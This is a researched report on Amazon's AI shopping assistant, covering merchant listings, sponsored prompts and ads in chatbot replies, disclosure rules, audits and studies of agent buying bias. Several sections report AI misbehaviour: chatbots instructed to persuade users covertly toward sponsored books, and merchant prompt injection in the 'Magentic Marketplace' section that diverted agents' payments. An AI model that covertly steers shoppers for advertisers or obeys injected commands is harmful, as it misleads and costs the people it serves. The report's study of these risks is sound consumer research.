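On paper, this is a generous offer. A small shop can show its products to people who are already searching for its brand and who might otherwise see only competitors' products. It pays Amazon nothing, so it keeps the whole sale price, and it still sets its own prices and return policy. In Steiner's *Amazon Adds Feeds So Merchants Can Get Exposure via Shop Direct*, Rob Gonzalez of Salsify, one of the feed companies, called it "a free, direct path to connect with new shoppers." Salsify benefits if more retailers need feeds, but some retailers are clearly interested. According to Doerr, even existing Amazon sellers use Shop Direct to show products they don't offer in Amazon's store.

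Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business, wasn't worried when Buy for Me orders first arrived around Christmas. "We were getting customers," she told Bloomberg. She changed her mind when those customers began complaining that the listings didn't match what they received.

It is less clear how many customers a typical retailer gains. Amazon said in March that it had referred customers to outside products "millions of times". If that means five million referrals, each of the 400,000 merchants received an average of about 12 over as much as a year. Well-known brands probably received far more and most small shops fewer. Amazon doesn't know how many of the visitors bought anything. Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that Amazon's own product data clearly benefited, but that the benefit to merchants was "not clear".

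Schock reported that by November Amazon was claiming tens of millions of customers had discovered hundreds of millions of products from other shops. Schock could not verify these figures, which still measure what people saw rather than what they bought.

Much of the retailers' case against the programme applies to Buy for Me rather than Shop Direct. Shop Direct links take customers to the retailer's own website, where they see the correct stock and can browse, while Buy for Me customers never visit the site. PaymentsJournal argues that retailers want people to browse their sites, and that any extra sales through Amazon may be a short-term gain. The generated email address also makes it harder to win customers back, because the retailer can't be sure that its marketing emails will reach anyone.

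Retailers like Moon object to both features because they don't want any association with Amazon, so free listings and better data don't satisfy them. "I would really like to see these things be opt-in versus opt-out," Moon said. That seems reasonable now that Amazon has a portal where retailers can sign up, although an opt-in rule would probably shrink the catalogue considerably, at least at first.

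## Advertising inside the assistant

Retailers pay nothing for a Shop Direct listing, but brands and sellers in Amazon's own store can pay to appear in the assistant's conversations. Amazon's main search ads are Sponsored Products, which promote a single item, and Sponsored Brands, which promote a company's range. Existing campaigns are automatically eligible to appear in Alexa for Shopping, according to the Amazon Ads article *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026).

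### Where the ads appear

In the simplest format, a shopper asks for a product and the assistant's reply includes an item that someone has paid to promote.

A sponsored prompt is a short question or suggestion that appears in the search results or on a product page before the shopper has asked the assistant anything. Kumar gives the example "Is this espresso machine good for small kitchens?" in *Amazon Sponsored Products & Brands AI Prompts*. Clicking the prompt opens a chat with the assistant or shows an answer on the same page.

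Alexa+ Conversational Ads run on Echo devices, outside the store's app and website. If a customer says "show me mirrorless cameras", a sponsored camera appears in the results, and the customer can ask about it or tell Alexa to add it to the cart. Amazon had been showing Sponsored Products in Alexa+ conversations on the Echo Show since August 2025, according to Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025).

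| | Ads in replies | Sponsored prompts | Alexa+ Conversational Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A relevant conversation in the store | A search or product page that fits the campaign | A relevant request to an Alexa device |
| Wording | Amazon doesn't explain how the assistant words its description of a sponsored product | Amazon's AI writes the prompt | Amazon doesn't explain who words the brand's message |
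| Label | Probably "Sponsored", as in ordinary search results | "Sponsored", at least on product pages | Amazon's article doesn't describe one |
| Charge | Probably per click, like the original campaign | Per click since 25 March 2026 | Probably per click, though a customer answering by voice doesn't click |

*Amazon Rufus AI Prompts*, a post on the blog of the vendor EcomClips, says that prompts carry a label, but Amazon's two articles about prompts don't mention one. Labeling is harder on an Echo, because someone cooking across the room may hear the recommendation without looking at the screen.

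Amazon tested prompts from November 2025 and began charging for them in March 2026, according to Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026). It enrolled existing campaigns by default. Amazon's software generates the prompts from product pages, the brand's pages in the store, campaign data and other information. PPC Land's *Amazon's AI shopping prompts are now billable* notes that advertisers don't write them.

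Advertisers can pause a prompt, but Amazon's advertising console lists it only after someone has clicked on it. An advertiser may therefore pay for at least one click on a prompt it has never read. According to EcomClips, the answer to a prompt can also suggest several products, so the shopper may end up looking at one other than the advertised product.

Amazon Ads' *Conversational marketing* compares prompts to "a knowledgeable sales associate". The comparison seems fair, since a sales associate may know a lot about a product but is also there to sell it.

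In June 2026, Amazon added conversational prompts to display ads on other websites, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web* (2026). That month it also launched ads on the Echo Show that let customers buy concert tickets or a Papa Johns pizza without leaving the ad. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) gives an example in which Alexa remembers the customer's favourite toppings from past conversations and offers a large pepperoni.

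When Amazon introduced shopping by text in November, it didn't say whether the conversations would include ads. *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026) notes that a text has room for only a few products. A single ad would take up more of the reply than of a page of search results.

### A lamp for a child's room

Amazon Ads calls it "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment" when a customer tells Alexa that they need the best lamp for their kid's room. In the store, the request might go through these steps. The lamps, bids and click rates are invented.

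1. **The request.** A parent types "best lamp for my kid's room" into the search bar. The assistant may already have the child's age from a conversation at home. Amazon says it uses shopping, browsing and purchase data to choose ads, but its article doesn't specify whether ads in the store can also use what people say to an Echo.
2. **The unpaid choices.** The assistant looks for suitable lamps. A seller can influence this step without buying an ad, for example by stating in the listing that the lamp is dimmable and stays cool.
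3. **The eligible ads.** Amazon looks for campaigns that fit the request. Advertisers influence this step through their targeting and bids. Amazon hasn't explained how it matches a whole conversation to keywords that advertisers chose for ordinary searches.
4. **The auction.** One company bids $1.20 a click for a desk lamp, and another bids 80 cents for a night light. Amazon predicts that 1% of parents would click on the desk lamp and 3% on the night light. A common method is to multiply the bid by the predicted click rate, which gives 1.2 cents for the desk lamp and 2.4 cents for the night light. The night light wins despite the lower bid. Amazon says it considers relevance as well as price, but its actual formula may differ.
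5. **The reply.** The assistant shows the night light and several unpaid lamps. Amazon hasn't said how many places it sells in a reply, whether an ad can come first, or whether the model has information about who paid when it describes the lamps.
6. **The product page.** The parent opens the page for the night light and clicks on a sponsored prompt, "Does this lamp stay cool?" The seller can influence the answer through the listing. If several reviewers complain that the lamp gets hot, a useful answer would mention it, but Amazon doesn't promise that in its description of prompts.

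### Amazon's two figures

Amazon says that nearly 20% of shoppers who use a prompt go on to ask more about the brand. Some of the rest may have got the answer they needed and bought the product. Amazon gives no comparison for the figure. Shoppers who click on a question about an espresso machine are already interested in it, so a better test would compare them with shoppers who clicked on an unpaid question about a similar machine.

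Amazon also says that adding prompts to a Sponsored Brands ad increases conversions, which are usually purchases, by 6%. The comparison is presumably with the same kind of ad without prompts. Amazon doesn't say how many campaigns it included, how long it measured them or whether it assigned prompts at random. If the assignment wasn't random, the campaigns with prompts might have had more conversions because their products were better.

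Even a real 6% increase might not be worthwhile for the advertiser, who also pays for clicks on the prompts. Some of the increase could also be business taken from other brands, since the parent needs only one lamp.

### Selling ads and giving advice

A parent who asks for the best lamp wants one that suits the child. Amazon earns money on any lamp the parent buys, but it earns more if the parent finds it through an ad. If an advertiser pays 80 cents per click and one click in ten leads to a sale, Amazon earns an extra $8 for each lamp sold. Amazon therefore has a reason to recommend an advertised lamp even when an unadvertised one is slightly better. It also has a reason not to, since a parent who gets bad advice may return the lamp and ask another company's chatbot next time.

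Amazon's advertising revenue was $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 11% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Rijo (2026) calculates in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* that it came to $78.0 billion over twelve months. That total includes video and display ads, and Amazon doesn't report how much comes from the assistant.

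Growth fell to 11% from 26% in the second quarter. Amazon attributed the drop mainly to moving Prime Day from July to June in most large countries, which shifted much of the sale's advertising into the second quarter. Chief executive Andy Jassy said outside shopping agents weren't the cause and predicted growth in the high teens for the fourth quarter, according to Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*.

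The Prime Day explanation is mostly right. Combining the second and third quarters removes the effect of the move, and advertising revenue for the two quarters together grew about 18%, from $33.4 billion to $39.5 billion. But growth had been 22%, excluding currency effects, in each of the four quarters to March. Exchange rates explain only a small part of the difference, so growth probably also slowed somewhat for reasons other than Prime Day.

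### Amazon's case for ads

Amazon argues that relevant ads help shoppers find things they would otherwise miss. In a statement on 31 August 2026, it said its early search results favoured products with many reviews and purchases, which made it hard for new products to appear. According to Amazon, people searching for phone charging cables saw cables that had been popular for years, but ads also introduced them to portable chargers, which turned out to be what many of them needed.

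This good argument could also apply to the assistant, since the products it recommends tend to have many reviews too. Amazon also says that about 92% of its ad placements don't go to the highest bidder, because it also predicts whether shoppers will find an ad useful. It estimates that this makes shoppers 58% more likely to see ads for products they would consider than if it ranked ads by bid alone.

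But an auction that ignores relevance is easy to beat. The parent would want to know whether the sponsored night light is better than the unpaid lamp it replaced, and Amazon gives no figure for that.

Amazon was responding to a lawsuit that the FTC and 22 states had filed the same day over its ad auctions. For years, Amazon had told advertisers that the winner would pay only "one cent more than the next highest bidder", according to *Maryland, FTC Sue Amazon Over Secret Ad Surcharge Scheme*, from the Maryland Attorney General's Office. The complaint alleges that Amazon secretly added a surcharge, which employees called a "soft reserve", according to PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon*. The FTC later alleged that Amazon raised auction prices by up to 250%, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*. Amazon denies misleading anyone and says no advertiser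 pays more than its bid.

The lawsuit concerns what advertisers paid for the same types of campaign that now supply ads to the assistant, so it won't settle whether shoppers get biased advice.

### Do people notice ads in a chatbot's answers?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), from Princeton University, reports the most useful experiment. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. They randomly made one book in five "sponsored" and promoted these books in different ways. The last column shows the average detection score. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

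| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of each page of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| In a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| In a chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

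Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People chose sponsored books about as often when a chat listed them first as they did with search, but far more often when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. It often persuaded by describing the other books less enthusiastically. Caveats and flat descriptions of the unsponsored books had the strongest association with a sponsored choice, although the researchers didn't vary these techniques separately.

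The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The researchers planned the sample to detect differences of about ten points, so they might have missed a modest benefit. The labels didn't solve the problem, though, because more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book.

People who had chatted with a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their free e-book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers explained the promotion, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. People might be more careful when buying a $300 espresso machine than when choosing a free e-book.

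The experiment suggests that an ad's position in the assistant's reply may matter less than how the model describes the product. A sponsored lamp with a neutral description would resemble the second row of the table. Sponsored prompts are closer to persuasion because they are meant to start a conversation about an advertiser's product, but no published evidence shows that Amazon instructs its assistant to disparage the alternatives.

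A smaller study also found that people miss labels. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang and colleagues had participants do tasks with chatbots, some of which worked ads into their answers. Only 35% felt able to recognise such ads. When the ads carried a "sponsored" icon, about half of the participants said they hadn't noticed it. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), the study's 179 participants sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed ads.

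People object more when someone asks them about ads directly. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 31 (64.6%) called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and two (4.2%) called them acceptable. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites research by Farmer and Harding, which found that when the profit motive is explicit, people can be willing to pay less for a product if an AI recommends it than if a human does. Shoppers may therefore resist advertising when they recognise it, but they often fail to recognise it in a conversation.

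Shoppers may be able to partly protect themselves. In an earlier experiment, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative after the company running the chatbot gently steered them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) followed up by testing short requests that a user could add, such as asking for a table. The best of these cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The study didn't test Amazon's assistant, but a shopper could try asking Alexa for Shopping to compare several lamps by price, brightness and reviews.

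### Disclosure rules

The FTC can act against deceptive advertising under its general powers. Its most direct advice on ads in AI answers is a 2023 blog post by FTC attorney Michael Atleson, according to Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about ‘unfair’ AI practices* (2023). The post is not binding. Its central point, quoted by The Fashion Law, is that "it should always be clear that an ad is an ad". It also calls for AI answers to distinguish clearly between paid and unpaid content.

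In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company could be guilty of deception if it steers AI answers towards goals it hasn't disclosed. The disclosure would have to be prominent, so a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The proposal is mostly about political and ideological steering, but the same reasoning could apply to a model that secretly favours advertisers.

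The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would require chatbots with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose paid recommendations in plain language, no later than the recommendation itself and without making the user scroll. Voice assistants would not be allowed to lower their volume for the disclosure. Users could also find out by asking whether payment had influenced any answer in the conversation.

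Salvi and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough. They suggest separating recommendations from advertising, or having independent auditors examine the instructions companies give their models. An audit of Alexa for Shopping could show whether advertisers pay only for a place in the reply or also for a more favourable description.

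## Independent tests of shopping assistants

People outside Amazon can test its assistant by asking it questions and checking the answers, though they can't read the instructions Amazon gives it. In the autumn of 2024, Rufus had just switched from replying with links to search results to showing five products that a shopper could buy with two clicks each, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon’s Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong*. Early testers found that the suggestions were often wrong. Kaziukėnas, who founded Marketplace Pulse, wrote that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) were "glaringly obvious in Rufus". ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is often wrong* reports that the chatbot sometimes didn't recommend the products a tester had asked for, or any products at all.

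Rufus did better a year later, when Bloomberg asked several chatbots to suggest a present for a mother. It was the only one that asked about her interests and the price range before answering, according to Fortune (2025). When told that she liked classic films, it suggested a DVD set starring Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn. The suggestion was sensible, but a single gift request is a limited test.

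### The dialect audit

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Cornell researchers Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested more systematically whether Rufus worked equally well for people who write in different varieties of English.

The researchers started with example questions that Amazon had published. They used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions with grammatical features that linguists have documented in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typos. This gave them 720 prompts, with 120 for each of the five dialects and 120 for standard American English.

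The researchers typed the prompts into Amazon's mobile app by hand, using a new account and clearing the chat history each time. They marked an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have some information. They marked it as incorrect if it contained false statements or if it answered a question about a particular product without pointing to relevant text on the product's page.

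One pair of prompts shows what could go wrong. Both concern a jacket whose page was open in the app:

- "is this jacket machine washable?"
- "this here jacket machine washable?"

Rufus answered the first prompt by identifying the fabric and giving the care instructions, but it answered the second with links to other jackets. The second prompt leaves out "is", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. Without the verb, the prompt resembles a keyword search for a machine-washable jacket, so Rufus may have treated it as one. This is a guess, since the researchers couldn't see how Rufus classified the prompt.

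The second prompt also adds the word "here", so this pair alone can't prove that the missing verb caused the failure. The totals for questions of this kind are more convincing. Rufus answered 6 of 108 incorrectly (6%) when the verb was included. When it was left out, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69%).

Across all the prompts, Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to those written in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. It also gave unsure answers significantly more often to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English. Typos made these problems worse. In one case, Rufus interpreted "olde TVs", a misspelling of "OLED TVs", as televisions with a "vintage aesthetic".

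A program generated the prompts, so the audit shows that Rufus handled certain grammar badly, but not how often real speakers of these dialects would get a bad answer. Someone who drops "is" in conversation may not do so when typing a question to a shop. The program also changed the prompts much more for some dialects than for others. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, so the lack of a significant difference for that dialect means little. An answer could also count as correct even if the product page was wrong.

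The audit also predates November 2025, when Amazon said that Rufus used several models, so the problem may have gone away. Anyone can check by asking Alexa for Shopping the same question with and without "is".

### Made in the USA

A small change in wording still made a large difference in the summer of 2026. On 30 July, the Center for Law and the Economy published a report on Alexa for Shopping and Sparky, Walmart's assistant. The center is hardly neutral about Amazon, since its co-founder Lina Khan chaired the FTC when it brought its 2023 case over Alexa recordings.

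Researchers asked Alexa for items such as boots and fly-fishing reels that were "made in the USA", and the assistant replied that it didn't have access to that information. When they asked for products "in the USA" instead, it listed American-made items, PPC Land reported. The Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute separately got the same result, which makes a passing glitch unlikely. Sparky was inconsistent in a similar way.

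Unlike the jacket question, which failed because it lacked a word, this request failed when the wording was more precise. The assistant evidently had some information on where products came from. Amazon may have designed the assistant to handle the exact phrase cautiously, since the FTC enforces rules on claims of American origin, or the software may have interpreted the two requests differently.

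Shopifreaks' *Alexa and Sparky can spot false made-in-USA labels, but don't care* (2026) reports that both assistants could notice when a made-in-USA label contradicted other details in a listing, but that neither retailer used this ability to police its listings. When the researchers asked why false labels persisted, Alexa replied that doing nothing was easier until the harm to American brands cost Amazon something. This answer is poor evidence of Amazon's motives, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a company's behaviour without any information about how the company made its decision.

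### The best price

Amazon told French customers that the assistant would help them find the right products at the best price. Le Recul's *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (2026) checked that promise on 28 November, the day after Black Friday, by comparing prices for five products that Amazon sold and shipped itself. The site didn't try the assistant on an account.

Two of the five products were cheaper at another shop, two cost the same, and one was clearly cheaper at Amazon. Amazon had also sold four of the five for less in the previous year. Five products, three of them Amazon's own devices, are too few to show how often Amazon has the best price. But according to Le Recul, the French assistant recommends only Amazon's offers. If so, it can't recommend the best price when another shop has it, however good its model is.

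Le Recul was more impressed by the price history. Amazon calculated its Black Friday discounts on the Echo Dot, the Kindle Paperwhite and the Fire TV Stick 4K Plus from the highest price on record. Customers who opened the assistant's one-year chart could see that the discounts were less generous than Amazon's red banner implied.

Le Recul also reports that the analytics company SmartScout asked AI assistants about eight product categories on 9 November. Amazon's assistant named 13 of the 24 best-selling brands, the same number as ChatGPT and more than Gemini. The test doesn't measure how good the recommendations were, since a best-selling brand isn't necessarily a good one.

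Alexa+, the other product in the merger, did worse in pogueman's review, *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. It got about half of 135 tasks right on an Echo Show. That score doesn't apply to the shopping assistant in Amazon's store, which does a different job.

### Is it right 97% of the time?

The internal document about Amazon's World Product Graph project also said that Amazon's AI search agent often provides inaccurate information, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Le Recul quotes a stronger passage, which said that many of Rufus's answers were factually wrong or incomplete and that customers lack the expertise to notice. Amazon replied that its own data showed about 97% accuracy worldwide.

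The document was a pitch for the project, so its writers had a reason to emphasise bad answers, while Amazon was defending a product it had just launched in several countries.

Both accounts could also be true, because average accuracy depends on what people ask. Suppose nine questions in ten are easy, such as "Where is my order?", and the assistant gets 99.5% of them right. It could then fail a quarter of the hard questions, such as whether a spare part fits an old dishwasher, and still average about 97%. A customer who mostly asks hard questions would reasonably call it unreliable. Even at 97% accuracy, 30,000 of every million answers would be wrong.

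Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity got shopping questions wrong 86% of the time. The study didn't test Amazon's assistant, so it doesn't show whether that assistant is better. Amazon's own figure looks much better, but Amazon used different questions and marked the answers itself.

### How a mock store isolates one cause

A question like "Which stapler should I buy?" usually has no right answer to check against, so researchers who study how agents choose products have to measure what influences the choice.

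In a real store, it is difficult to tell why an AI agent chose a product. The stapler at the top of the page often also has the most reviews and a good price, so any of these could explain the agent's choice. To separate these factors, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. It showed eight products in two rows of four, using Amazon listings for staplers, toothpaste, washing machines and five other categories.

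For each category, the team created 500 versions of the page. Software shuffled the products at random, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly gave some of them labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". An agent then looked at each version and bought one product for a typical person. Because good and bad products were equally likely to appear in the top row, any preference for that row across thousands of pages must have been caused by the position itself.

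To separate the effects of a product's position, labels, price, rating, reviews and general appeal, the team fitted a conditional logit model, which adds these effects into a score for each product. The probability that the agent buys a product is *e* raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the eight products' scores.

For Claude Sonnet 4, one extra star added 4.913 points, so a tenth of a star added about 0.49. That multiplies the odds of a purchase by *e* to the power of 0.49, or about 1.63, which would raise a product's chance of being bought from 10% to 15.4%.

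The table shows how other changes affect a product that starts with a 10% chance. Allouah and colleagues give the figures for labels and ratings, and the other two rows follow from their estimates.

| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
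| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models responded more to an extra tenth of a star in a product's rating than to a 10% price cut. The Autopilot study found that products Amazon's assistant recommended had more reviews than others, but couldn't show that the reviews were the reason. In the mock store, having more reviews did make these three models more likely to choose a product (see the row for reviews).

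Position had a large effect too. All three models chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top made up for roughly doubling its price. Buying an ad could therefore still be worthwhile despite the "Sponsored" label, because ads usually appear in better positions.

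The team also ran tests that had a right answer. When products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated one 28.7% of the time, and the older GPT-4o did so 71.7% of the time. The newer models almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand.

In another experiment, a second AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing features, while everything else stayed the same. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model that did the buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised the share by 23.6 points. Amazon sellers who rewrite their listings for AI can't isolate the effect as precisely.

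These exact numbers are now out of date, though the method has held up better. Even during the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the model's bias flipped from the bottom row to the top. A seller who had planned around the column one model picked most often would have had to start again within months.

### Agents that deal with other agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, where customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' own agents and pay. The agent in the mock store only had to look at a page. The researchers filled the market with invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors, in versions with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

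The researchers scored each purchase in dollars. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and the dish costs $11 on average. They would value the meal at twice that, or $22. If the agent pays $10 at a suitable restaurant, the customer gains $12. If the restaurant has no live music, the meal counts as worthless and the customer loses $10. Real customers are usually more forgiving, so the scores probably exaggerate the loss when a purchase almost matches the request.

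When the agents received only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. More choice made the results worse. As an ordinary keyword search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal setting.)

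One likely reason is that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. This does harm only when the offers differ in quality. With 100 businesses to contact, the first reply may well come from an unsuitable one, and a better restaurant that answers more slowly loses the order.

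The order of the search results hardly mattered to the stronger models. GPT-4.1 chose about equally among three identical businesses wherever they appeared in the list, although in the mock store it strongly favoured the first column. Because the same model can have a strong position bias in one setting and almost none in another, neither result necessarily applies to Amazon's assistant.

Bansal and colleagues also had businesses cheat, for example by inventing awards or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. The second trick, called prompt injection, often diverted every payment to the cheating business when the agent ran on GPT-4o or one of the small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the tricks.

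Agents still differed widely a year later. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test of nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs in total. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model did the same number of runs, the other eight would have averaged about 42%. Amazon has named Claude Sonnet, a different line of models, as part of its assistant, so the Opus result gives customers little evidence of how that assistant would perform.

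### From a mock store to a real customer

The agents in the mock store were shopping for a stranger who, according to their instructions, had no particular requirements. Amazon's assistant can often use years of a customer's orders. For a request like "add my regular dog treats", those orders largely determine which product to add, so a rating a tenth of a star higher for another brand shouldn't change the result.

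Allouah and colleagues tried a very simple form of personalisation by telling the agents to ignore position and prioritise price. The agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but position still affected their choices. A purchase history might similarly change which features matter without removing the influence of the order in which the model receives the products. But one sentence about price is a poor substitute for a customer's actual history, so this is only weak evidence.

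The mock store is probably more informative about first-time purchases, such as a surfboard for someone who has never bought sports equipment. Even then, Amazon's assistant doesn't have to look at a page the way a shopper does. In the experiment closest to this, Allouah and colleagues gave the agents a plain text list instead of a page. Order also affected the agents' choices there. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

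Another difference is how much the choice of product depends on taste. The mock store sold mostly practical things like toilet paper and mousepads. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), a study of people using Rufus, participants shopped for a monitor and a chair, but also for a summer wedding outfit and a jacket for a group hike. A customer's past purchases should matter more for the wedding outfit than for the monitor, and average ratings should matter less.

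The tests of Amazon's own assistant don't fill this gap, because Harvey and colleagues used a new account and cleared the chat each time, and Autopilot used a single account. Outsiders can't randomize Amazon's prices, but they could vary the purchase histories of test accounts. For example, they could open 100 accounts, order oat milk on a random half of them, and then ask the assistant for the best coffee creamer from each account. If the accounts that ordered oat milk got more non-dairy suggestions, the purchase history would be the cause.

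## What Amazon's usage and sales figures show

Outsiders can check the assistant's answers, but only Amazon has full data on how many people use it and what they spend. Amazon reported 250 million Rufus users in its October 2025 results (Amazon, 2025). Its February 2026 results included an estimate of extra sales, and its July 2026 results compared users' orders with those of other customers. On a call with investors that July, executives put the number of users at more than 350 million, according to *Amazon customers are embracing Alexa for Shopping* (Wassel, 2026).

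| Date | Amazon's figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | "250 million customers using it this year", who are "60% more likely to complete a purchase" | Quarterly results, Amazon |
| November 2025 | "monthly average users up 149% and interactions up 210%"; users over 60% more likely to buy "during that shopping trip" | Website post, Amazon |
| 5 February 2026 | "300 million+ customers" and "nearly $12 billion in incremental annualized sales last year" | Quarterly results, Amazon |
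| 30 July 2026 | Active users "close to doubling", interactions "up over 5x year-over-year", and US users spending "over 40% more per order" | Quarterly results, Amazon |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 350 million users | Call with investors, Wassel |
| 29 October 2026 | More than 400 million users in the past 12 months | Website post, Walk-Morris |
| 29 October 2026 | Interactions up 570%, and US users spending 50% more per order | Results and call, Constantin |

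### Who counts as a user

Amazon doesn't say how much someone has to use the assistant to be counted. Presumably a customer who asked one question in January counts the same as one who asks something every day.

The counts also cover different periods. The 250 million used Rufus between January and late October 2025, while the 400 million used the assistant over a full year, which gives occasional users more time to be counted. It is fairer to compare the 300 million, apparently for all of 2025, with the 400 million for the 12 months to October 2026, an increase of about a third.

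The 400 million also includes people who used the assistant when it was called Rufus. It had that name in the United States for more than half of the 12 months, and in most other countries until after the count ended. Many of the users must have been in those other countries, because 400 million is more than the population of the United States.

Amazon has published growth rates for monthly users, but not the number of users. Fortune (2025) reported from the October 2025 earnings call that monthly active users had grown 140%. Amazon gave a figure of 149% in a post a few weeks later, perhaps because the post covered a later month. PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%* seems to have mistakenly applied the 140% to the yearly count of 250 million. A monthly count would be more informative than a yearly one because it would show how many people come back.

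### What counts as an interaction

The three growth figures for interactions are easier to compare as multiples. An increase of 210% means 3.1 times as many interactions as a year earlier, and 570% means 6.7 times as many. "Up over 5x" could mean more than five or more than six times as many.

In the second quarter of 2026, active users nearly doubled from a year earlier while interactions rose at least fivefold, so the average active user had more than two and a half times as many interactions. People may have used the assistant more because they found it more useful, but the increase may also reflect Amazon's decision to show AI answers by default in the US search bar from 13 May.

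Amazon doesn't define an interaction in its results. If an answer that appears above the search results counts as one, a shopper who types "Breville Barista Express vs Pro" has interacted with the assistant without choosing to, whereas a year earlier they would have had to click the Rufus icon. Some of the growth could then come from moving the assistant rather than from a change in what shoppers wanted. Amazon could clarify this by reporting how many people ask a follow-up question or open the chat themselves.

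Prime Day's move from July to June probably inflated the fivefold increase, which compares a quarter that had Prime Day with one that didn't. If the 570% is for the third quarter alone, the move lowered that figure, and the underlying growth was probably faster.

### Why users might buy more anyway

The 60% figure could mean that the assistant persuades people to buy, or at least helps them decide. Chief executive Andy Jassy drew a similar conclusion on the October 2025 call, saying the results showed that this kind of shopping can increase the share of visits that end in a purchase (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

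But people choose whether to use the assistant, and those who do may already have been more likely to buy. Such a selection effect could produce the whole 60% by itself.

In an invented example, a store sells tents and its assistant has no effect on whether anyone buys one. Half of the visitors who have booked a campsite for next weekend buy a tent, compared with one in ten of those who are just looking. The visitors with a booking also ask the assistant more often, because they are keener to know whether a tent is waterproof.

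| | 1,000 visitors who use the assistant | 1,000 visitors who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Have booked a campsite | 550, of whom 275 buy | 250, of whom 125 buy |
| Just looking | 450, of whom 45 buy | 750, of whom 75 buy |
| Total buyers | 320 (32%) | 200 (20%) |

The assistant's users are 60% more likely to buy than other visitors (32% versus 20%). But visitors with a booking buy half the time whether or not they use the assistant, and visitors who are just looking buy a tenth of the time either way, so the store would still sell 520 tents without it.

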